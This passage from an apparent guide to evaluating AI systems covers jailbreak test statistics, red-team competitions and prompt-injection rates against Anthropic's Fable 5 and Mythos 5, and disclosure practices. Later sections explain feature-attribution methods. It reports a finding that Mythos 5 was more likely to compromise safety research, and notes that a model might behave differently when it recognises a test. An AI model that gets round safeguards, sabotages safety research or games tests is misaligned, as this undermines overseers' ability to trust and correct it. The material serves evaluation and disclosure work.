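A system that fails 0.3% of the time would still get through 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence a clean test of that size can't rule out failure rates below 0.3%. In a million uses, a 0.3% rate means about 3,000 failures. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, so it would take about 300,000 clean trials to bring the limit down to one in 100,000.

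In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the results of testing four models against *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It counted a jailbreak as *universal* if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the last two, up to about 0.3% of attacks assembled in the same way could still be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI built all its attacks from publicly documented methods, so this estimate doesn't cover attacks that use new methods.

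When a test finds no failures, repeating the same prompts adds little evidence that the system is reliable. If 1,000 trials consist of 50 prompts run 20 times each, and whether the system fails depends only on the prompt, the test has only 50 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 6% instead of 0.3%.

### Simula's analysis of the card

While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula published an assessment of Anthropic's reporting. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models.

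Their first complaint was that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or its own scoring methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Evaluators also had trouble testing the models themselves, because Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners and Fable 5's safeguards interrupted some benchmark questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the API refused such questions by default, while the coding tool Claude Code passed them to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. Each evaluator had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring the product with its refusals and substitutions, so two honestly reported scores for "Fable 5" might not be comparable.

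Simula's second complaint was that Anthropic had reported safety regressions under a reassuring headline. It cited worse handling of self-harm, weaker resistance to prompt injection, and a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

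The card's text supports part of this criticism. In the executive summary, Anthropic described Mythos 5's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and highlighted its record result on Gray Swan's test. It did not mention the browser tests, in which attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with the safeguards then in use, against 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic nevertheless called Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against prompt injection. The summary also omitted AISI's finding about safety research. Simula gives that finding only as a ratio, though, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would be very different from a rise from 10% to 70%.

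The criticism is less fair on self-harm, because Anthropic reported those regressions in the executive summary and said that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Later in the card, Anthropic responds to the browser result, reporting that it had built updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test and planned to deploy them across its products.

Simula's third complaint was about a hidden safeguard. In the launch version of the card, Anthropic wrote that its limits on requests to help build competing frontier models "will not be visible to the user". The card disclosed the safeguard on page 13, but users would not be told when it gave them a weaker answer. An evaluator whose questions triggered the safeguard would unknowingly have measured a deliberately weakened model. According to aicentral, in *Grounded*, developers objected within hours, and within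 two days Anthropic apologised, called the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever it switched them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction but replaced the passage on 11 June and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

Simula found irreproducible results throughout the industry, and regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although Anthropic had stopped reporting some details of such leaks.

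### The suspension of Fable 5

In the executive summary, Anthropic also wrote that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after release, the US government forced both models offline because of a suspected jailbreak.

Anthropic had a fair amount of evidence for its claim. It separates task-specific jailbreaks, which unlock one hacking task, from universal ones, which unlock most or all of them. In a public competition with prizes, participants made about 100,000 attempts on a different model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, all unsuccessful. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a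 block. Anthropic disclosed these limits. It also built an automated attacker that could return to earlier points, which completed 5% of a set of simple hacking tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards.

Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model, and they warned that the time they had needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

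The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which someone used a jailbreak to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and it found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, the order followed work by Amazon researchers, who had reportedly told Anthropic first.

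On 27 June the government let some US organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that looks for dangerous requests. For a while, the classifier also sent some routine coding work to Opus 4.8.

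The suspension doesn't show that Anthropic's claim was false. The company had allowed for jailbreaks, and by its account this one was narrow. Outsiders can't check that account without details from the government. The claim is weak because "extremely difficult" could fit almost any outcome. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic predicted more specifically that the safeguards would hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. AISI's jailbreak for single questions took hours, so that prediction can be right only if it refers to longer tasks or universal jailbreaks. An official who read only the summary would not have learned that testers had found no universal jailbreak, or that experts could get some forbidden answers within hours.

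The claim about the repair also needs more detail. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts still got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real risk could be much lower, because Anthropic can spot and suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier. Readers would need to know how many cases Anthropic tried, how varied they were, and what happened when testers repeated them to judge the risk.

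### Comparing tests with behaviour in use

The Fable 5 episode is a poor test of whether pre-release results predict behaviour after release, because nobody published a success rate for the June jailbreak and Anthropic had changed the safeguards by the time FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July. Evidence from use can still change a developer's risk estimate. After disclosing incidents involving its models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

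Failure rates before and after release are comparable only if the same failure is counted in the same way. In the hospital's test, nine of 400 summaries left out an allergy, a rate of 2.25%. Suppose that in the tool's first three months doctors sign 6,000 summaries and report 60 missing allergies, or 1%. Because doctors report only the omissions they notice, the lower rate doesn't show that the tool does better in use than in the test. A pharmacist then checks 400 randomly chosen drafts, saved before the doctors corrected them, and finds ten omissions, or 2.5%. This suggests that the original test was about right and that the doctors were catching only about two omissions in five.

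If the two rates differed, the hospital would have to work out why. The notes may have changed, the provider may have altered the model, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

### Recording a vulnerability

Once staff know that a system fails in a repeatable way, they should give the failure its own record. The table below contains one such record for Anthropic's browser result and another, with invented details, for the hospital.

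| Field | Mythos 5 in a browser | Hospital's summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Class of weakness | Prompt injection | Omission of a recorded allergy |
| Conditions | Extended reasoning on; attacker can place text on a page the model views | Mostly notes of more than 20 pages |
| Severity | No rating; worst if the model can read private data and act for the user | High; a patient could be given the drug |
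| Success or failure rate | 6.5% of attempts; 25 of 129 scenarios within ten attempts | 9 of 400 notes on one run; 14 of 400 on at least one of five runs |
| Affected versions | Mythos 5, and probably Fable 5 | Provider's pinned snapshot with hospital prompt 12 |
| Fix | Updated safeguards, not yet deployed when the card came out | Software copies the allergy list straight from the record |
| Remaining risk | No successes in 129 scenarios; up to 2.3% of similar ones could still be open | No omissions in 400 notes; the true rate could be up to 0.75% |

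The limits in the last row are valid only if the final check used fresh cases. If engineers designed a fix around the same 129 scenarios, a perfect score on them would be weak evidence that the fix works on new ones. The record should also have a date, because a later model or prompt can bring back an old weakness.

Severity is the hardest field to fill in consistently. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Days later, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious another jailbreak was. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale, the Jailbreak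 Rating Framework.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, for how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain carrying the most weight. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if attackers could do the same thing with tools they already have, so this score changes over time. IT Brief New Zealand reports an example from the earlier draft, in which help finding a certain software flaw would have been a major gain before the flaw became public, but is no gain now that ordinary scanners detect it.

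By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the suspension would score at or near zero on capability gain. That score may be right, but the companies that wrote the scale would benefit from low ratings, and someone has to check what the attacker could have done without the model. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The scale also covers only hacking, so the hospital can't use it.

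### Publication, staged disclosure and confidential reports

The public copy of a vulnerability record can leave out the input that triggers the failure. How much else it should include depends on who could use the information and for what.

*Immediate publication* warns everybody at once, including customers who could switch off the affected feature. It also lets other researchers check the finding. But attackers can use the details until a fix arrives. Immediate publication makes most sense for failures nobody would want to exploit, such as the missing allergies.

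In *staged disclosure*, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the developer first and publishes later, usually after a fix or an agreed deadline. Security researchers have long handled ordinary software flaws this way. This is more complicated for AI models because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so telling only one developer can leave other companies' users exposed.

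*Confidential reporting* permanently limits the details to the developer, a regulator or a small group. This protects dangerous information, but everyone else has to rely on the recipients' judgement, as the dispute over the Fable 5 order showed.

A developer can publish some parts of a finding and restrict others. For biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends publishing the research question, the models tested, sample tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations. It recommends sharing fully specified threat models and detailed methods only with trusted networks, and keeping specific vulnerabilities private. Some items can change tier depending on the results. This is sensible for biology, but customers also need to know that a vulnerability exists, which versions it affects and whether there is a fix. Developers could usually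 publish this without helping an attacker.

Outsiders who find a flaw have often had no obvious place to report it. Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard *flaw report* for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covering all kinds of safety problems as well as security holes. The finder would record the system and version, the time, the context, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and its likely severity and prevalence. They also wanted providers to run broad reporting programmes with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared channel to send reports to every company a flaw might affect.

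Companies have since adopted parts of this. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to receive reports of potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, according to Quartz (2026). It also agreed to share information about jailbreaks and misuse with the US government. The Forum's scale could eventually give companies a common way to rank reports. But these steps mostly concern hacking, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted programmes to accept any serious flaw. The scale also doesn't protect researchers from legal action, and most large providers still restrict benchmarking in their contracts.

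The hospital would therefore have to send its report on missing allergies through the provider's ordinary customer support, unless its contract names someone to receive it. The report should include the model identifier, prompt version, settings, dates and failure counts, along with an invented patient record that produces the same omission, so the provider can reproduce the fault without seeing real patients' notes.

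## Computing a feature attribution and recording how it was made

The lender can compute a feature attribution to find out why its tree ensemble rated one applicant a high default risk. Three methods are common, and they can produce different numbers for the same decision because each defines an input's contribution differently.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on this idea, with a model's inputs as the members. The lender would use it to divide the gap between one applicant's score and the average score:

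1. Choose a rule for averaging out *absent* inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set *S* have the applicant's values.
2. Start with every input absent, add the inputs one at a time, and note how much *v* changes with each.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, and average the changes for each input.

With *d* inputs, input *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

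where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

The lender's old logistic regression makes a good first example. The applicant with debt at 40% of income, one missed payment and five years in the job had *z* = −1.1. Suppose the average borrower has debt at 30%, 0.25 missed payments and eight years in the job, which gives an average *z* of −2.4. Since the formula for *z* only adds terms together, the order makes no difference, and each contribution is a coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average:

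- debt: 0.04 × (40 − 30) = 0.4
- missed payments: 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6
- years in the job: −0.1 × (5 − 8) = 0.3

The contributions add up to 1.3, the whole gap between −2.4 and −1.1.

Without the missed payment, *z* would fall by 0.8, not 0.6. The attribution is smaller because it compares the applicant with an average borrower, who has 0.25 missed payments, rather than with a borrower who has none. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) found published papers claiming that increasing an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's attribution. No standard method supports that claim without further assumptions.

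Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not shrink when the model changes to rely on it more. But the proof takes *v* as given, so it doesn't establish which rule the lender should use for absent inputs.

Calculating Shapley values directly takes a lot of computation because it uses every possible set of inputs. Fourteen inputs have 16,384 possible sets, and thirty have over a billion. For most models, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. Tree ensembles are an exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm can calculate exact values for them quickly.

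### A local linear approximation

LIME finds a simple formula that imitates the model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it a year before SHAP. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or changing numbers in a row.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy *z* a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original *x*, such as π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²).
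4. Fit a linear formula *g* with at most *K* inputs, choosing the coefficients that make Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible, where *f* is the model.

The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. They describe how the output changes around this applicant, whereas Shapley values divide up the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. Using 5,000 copies on a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. Explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

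"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the test posts had the same headers.

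LIME assumes that the model is nearly linear around the input, and tree ensembles often aren't. Suppose the lender's ensemble puts the risk of default at 10% for debt below 45% of income and at 30% above it. For an applicant at 40%, copies within two points of the original all score 10%, so the fitted line is flat and debt seems irrelevant. If the lender changes only σ, the width of the neighbourhood, so that the copies range ten points either way, some cross the threshold and the line slopes upwards. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the result to the user. Random sampling also adds variation, one of the sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

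### Integrated gradients

For neural networks, developers can use *gradients*, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient at the input can mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−5*x*). Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at *x* = 1 the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.034. Someone who looked only at this gradient would conclude that *x* hardly matters.

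Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient along a path. The user chooses a *baseline* *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and input *i* receives

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

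In the example above, this gives the full 0.993. With several inputs, the contributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. They advise checking the total contribution against the difference in outputs and adding steps if the two are too far apart.

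Each step needs a gradient, so the user must have access to the network's weights, which the hospital lacks. The lender has its model file, but the model is a tree ensemble, whose output is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a loan limit is the smaller of two caps, €10,000 based on income and €30,000 based on collateral, and both caps are zero at the baseline. Along the straight path from the baseline, the income cap is always smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole €10,000 to it. Shapley's method averages over both orders of raising the caps. The first cap raised adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds €10,000, so each cap is assigned €5,000. Sundararajan and colleagues, who used the same function but not the loan example, called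 the choice between such results "somewhat subjective".

The developers of integrated gradients argued that it was the only path-based method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. A user who doesn't need those conditions has no mathematical reason to prefer integrated gradients.

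### Current practice

For tabular data like the lender's, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP if the model is a tree ensemble. They report that LIME and sampled Shapley values remain competitive for other models of such data. Integrated gradients is still common for images, but they consider the black baseline almost always wrong and suggest a blurred or average image instead.

They call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The hospital's tool writes a page of text, so somebody has to turn that output into a number before dividing it among the parts of the input. The hospital could use the share of repeated runs in which the summary mentions a penicillin allergy, then delete one passage of the notes at a time and see which deletions lower that share. This needs only the API, but each deletion takes many runs because the model's answers vary.

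The lender could also go back to a model that needs no attribution. In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) advise using a model people can read whenever it performs well enough. If the tree ensemble predicts defaults only slightly better than the logistic regression did, the gain may not justify the extra work of explaining the ensemble.

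### One model, two correct attributions

The rule for absent inputs can determine whether an attribution points to discrimination. Suppose the lender's model uses only postcode, and outputs 1 (refuse) for one half of a city and 0 (lend) for the other. The data also record whether each applicant belongs to a legally protected ethnic group. In these data, everyone in the refused half does and nobody in the other half does. Half the applicants live in each part, so the average output is 0.5. The applicant lives in the refused half, so the model outputs 1. The arithmetic comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses two unnamed inputs.

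The task is to divide the difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, between postcode and group. This requires the average output for each set of known inputs:

| Known inputs | Absent inputs drawn independently | Absent inputs drawn conditionally on the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 1 |
| Group only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when the group is known and the postcode is not. An independent draw picks from each half of the postcodes equally often, so the average output is 0.5. A conditional draw always picks from the refused half, because every member of the group lives there, so the output is 1.

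The two possible orders are postcode first and group first. In each sum below, the first bracket is the change when the input comes first, and the second is the change when it comes last.

With independent draws:

- postcode: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5
- group: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

With conditional draws:

- postcode: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25
- group: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

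Both results are correct. Independent draws measure what the program does with each input. Overwriting the group column would not change the output, so group gets an attribution of zero. Conditional draws measure how much each fact reveals about the output. Anyone who learns only that the applicant belongs to the group can predict the refusal, so group gets the same attribution as postcode.

An engineer who wants to repair the model needs the attribution from independent draws. That attribution could badly mislead an investigator looking for discrimination, because it gives the group feature zero even though the model refuses every member of the group and nobody else. Conditional draws could instead lead the investigator to conclude, wrongly, that the model reads the group column.

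Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but approximated them by assuming that inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition, because an explanation of a program should assign zero attribution to an input the program ignores. But independent draws create applicants who can't exist in the data, such as a member of the group in the other half of the city. That is harmless here, but a model that uses both columns was not trained on such applicants, and its output for them may be meaningless. Conditional draws avoid this but require estimating how all the inputs vary together, which is hard with more than a few inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend independent draws as the default for tables, with a discussion of conditional draws where inputs are meaningfully linked. A lender checking for discrimination should compute attributions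 both ways.

Neither result predicts what would happen if an applicant's circumstances changed. For instance, changing jobs may raise someone's income but reset their years in the job to zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version that includes such links, but the lender would have to supply a diagram of which facts affect which. Researchers usually call independent draws "interventional", which is confusing because the intervention changes the program's inputs, not anything in the applicant's life.

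### What to record

Someone else can reproduce an attribution only if the lender has recorded how it computed the original. The table shows an example record with invented details.

| Item | Lender's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Model 3.1, with the SHA-256 hash of its file | A retrained model can give different contributions for the same score |
| Input | The applicant's row, as the model received it | Earlier software may have filled gaps or rescaled numbers |
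| Output explained | Log-odds of default (the equivalent of *z*) | Contributions to a probability are different numbers |
| Method and software | TreeSHAP with independent draws; `shap` 0.52.0 | Defaults differ between packages and versions |
| Background data or baseline | 1,000 past loans, saved as a file with its own hash | They define the average that the applicant is compared with |
| Number of samples | Exact calculation, given the 1,000 loans | LIME needs its number of copies and σ; integrated gradients needs its number of steps |
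| Random seed | 2718, used to pick the 1,000 loans | Another seed would pick other loans |
| Result | Average output and every contribution | Anyone can check that they add up to the score |

The model output that an attribution explains is easy to overlook. According to the documentation for SHAP's tree explainer, its standard setting gives contributions in log-odds for a two-way classifier built with XGBoost, a popular package for tree ensembles, and in probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn. A contribution of 0.4 multiplies the odds of default by about 1.5 in the first case and adds 40 percentage points to the probability in the second.

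Software may also set the rule for absent inputs without the user noticing. If the user supplies background data, SHAP's tree explainer draws absent inputs independently of the known ones. Otherwise, it follows the branches of each tree and weights them by how many training examples went down each one. SHAP added this automatic selection in version 0.47. shapiq, another Python library, follows the branches by default. Bug fixes can also change results. SHAP's *Release notes* for version 0.51.0 (March 2026) list a fix for branch-following calculations that returned invalid numbers.

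Some packages record part of this information automatically. Alibi attaches the method and its settings to each explanation. The R package kernelshap can pick 200 background rows at random if the user provides none, and stores with the result the rows it used.

The choice of background rows can change which reasons an applicant hears first. In the logistic regression example, debt contributed 0.4 and years in the job 0.3. Suppose the standard deviation among borrowers is 15 points for debt and six years for time in the job, and the two are unrelated. With 100 random background rows, each contribution has a standard error of 0.06:

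0.04 × 15 / √100 = 0.1 × 6 / √100 = 0.06.

The 0.1 difference between them has a standard error of about 0.085, so the two reasons would swap places in about one run in eight. With 1,000 rows, they would almost never swap. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows, and a lender that has to state its principal reasons for refusing credit should use the upper end of that range.

Sarpong and Commey propose a longer checklist of ten items, which also covers how the user grouped the inputs, tests of faithfulness and known weaknesses of the method. Their worked example is a credit-risk model with 14 inputs, and its record includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. The record describes the calculation as exact, with no sampling error, but the 1,000 reference rows are a sample. Another person would need to know which rows were used, and the record doesn't identify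 them. The checklist also omits the software version.

Even a perfect record shows only that a second person can get the same numbers. It is harder to establish whether those numbers describe the model accurately, because nobody has a set of true explanations to compare them with, as Seth and Sankarapu (2025) point out in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision, as in "the loan would have been granted if your debt had been below 32% of your income". An attribution divides a score among the input features but does not show what would change the outcome.

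The lender's 20% refusal threshold corresponds to *z* = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39. The applicant's *z* is −1.1, so it has to fall by about 0.29. Removing the missed payment would more than do that. Either of these changes would also be enough:

- debt at 32% of income instead of 40%: *z* = −1.42, or 19.5%
- eight years in the job instead of five: *z* = −1.4, or 19.8%

The missed payment had the largest attribution, but the applicant can't undo it. Debt had a smaller one, yet paying some of it off is probably the quickest way to get a loan. The attributions don't include the lender's threshold, so an applicant who saw only the attributions could easily miss this option.

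Counterfactuals are also easier to verify, because the lender can run the model once on the altered row and see whether the decision changes. But there are usually several, and the lender decides which to report. In the postcode example, it could truthfully tell the applicant that a different postcode would have led to a loan, and never mention the ethnic group.

### Explanation cards

Applicants tend to read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that $15,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also think that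 people in a similar position would get the same advice. If the model is complicated, any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to check such assumptions and attach a card listing which conclusions the explanation does and doesn't support. Their example is a loan card for a decision tree trained on old German credit data. A refused applicant is advised to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice remains valid if the applicant saves more, but not if they open a checking account, which few people would guess. The applicant's housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might. The same advice works for similar applicants under 26.5 years old.

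The limits on the card come from the tree. Each branch on the way to an end point sets an upper or lower limit on one input, and everyone within all the limits gets the same decision. Günther and colleagues prove that without such a region of stability, a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how the model treats other inputs, at least for a very broad class of models.

In their medical example, a doctor uses a model to predict heart disease and sees a SHAP card for a 43-year-old patient. Age has a contribution of −0.22, and in a plot of many patients, the contribution of age is higher for older patients. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. That conclusion is safe only if the model is close to *additive*, meaning that each input has its own separate effect on the output. In one of their examples, the plotted contributions rose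 with age, but the model's prediction fell when they increased only the patient's age. Changing the age had also changed the contributions of other inputs.

To detect this, the card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age within the range found in that group, and runs the model again. It then draws two dotted lines around the plot to show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate the effect of age. If they are far apart, the card displays a warning that the plot does not reflect how the prediction changes.

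The cards are a good idea, but the evidence for them is still thin. Günther and colleagues have not tested them on applicants or doctors, and leave for future work the questions of which conclusions people draw and whether a card prevents the wrong ones. The loan card covers a single decision tree, which a person can often follow without help. In the lender's ensemble of several hundred trees, limits worked out this way would have to hold in every tree at once, and might be too narrow for the advice to be useful. The dotted lines on the medical card come from 50 patients, so a new patient could fall outside them.

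The loan card also lacks a model version and an expiry date. By the time an applicant has followed the card's advice for two years, the lender may be using a different model, so it should say how long it will honour the advice. The lender could also test the cards on its own staff. It would give explanations to two groups of loan officers, give the cards to only one group, and ask both to predict the model's decisions on altered applications.

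## Checking whether an attribution is true to the model

A loan officer who reads an explanation correctly will still be misled if its numbers don't describe the model. The lender has no true explanation to compare an attribution with, so it can't simply mark the attribution right or wrong. It can, however, run checks that a faithful attribution should pass, starting with those that take the least effort.

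| Check | What a failure looks like | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | The main reasons change places between runs | The method may make the same error every time |
| Change the baseline or background data | A contribution changes sign or drops out of the main reasons | Another reasonable baseline may still give other reasons |
| Compare methods | Two methods that answer the same question rank the inputs differently | Methods with the same weakness can agree and be wrong |
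| Randomise the weights or training labels | The explanation hardly changes | An explanation can depend on the model and still describe it badly |
| Remove the inputs ranked highest | The output moves no more than when random inputs go | The model may be reacting to an unnatural input |
| Plant a known shortcut in a test model | The attribution misses the shortcut, or flags it in a clean model | Staff may not recognise a real shortcut |

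### New seeds and new baselines

LIME and sampled Shapley values use random draws, so their numbers shift a little with each seed. If the order of the main reasons changes between seeds, the lender needs more samples. Taking four times as many roughly halves the random error. Exact TreeSHAP with a fixed set of background loans has no random error, so passing this check doesn't show that its attributions are faithful to the model.

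Retraining the model with a new seed is a harsher check. *Signal or noise* describes neural networks trained to classify heart traces, using the same data but different seeds. All the networks performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The attribution method may not be at fault, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different reasons. The main reason the lender gives an applicant could therefore change at the next retraining even if the decision doesn't.

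This is hardest to avoid when two inputs carry nearly the same information, like postcode and ethnic group in the earlier example. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In a closely linked pair, either input is equally likely to rank higher. The paper's remedy is to average SHAP values over many models. This makes the ranking more stable, but the average may not describe the one model that refused the applicant.

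The lender can use the logistic regression to check how the baseline affects the contributions. Compared with the average borrower, the applicant's debt contributed 0.4 to *z*, the missed payment 0.6, and five years in the job 0.3. Borrowers under 30 have, on average, debt at 35% of income, half a missed payment and three years in the job. If the lender compares the applicant only with them, the contributions become 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Time in the job now counts in the applicant's favour, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both sets of numbers are correct, so the lender has to choose a comparison group and tell the applicant which one it used.

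### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

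Such a conflict doesn't always mean that a method is wrong. In the lender's logistic regression, the gradient for years in the job is −0.1 because each extra year lowers the risk. The Shapley contribution is +0.3 because it compares this applicant with the average borrower, who has more years in the job.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. The pairs agreed more on which inputs were in the top five, but this is a weak measure with only seven inputs. Any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would share 71% of their inputs on average.

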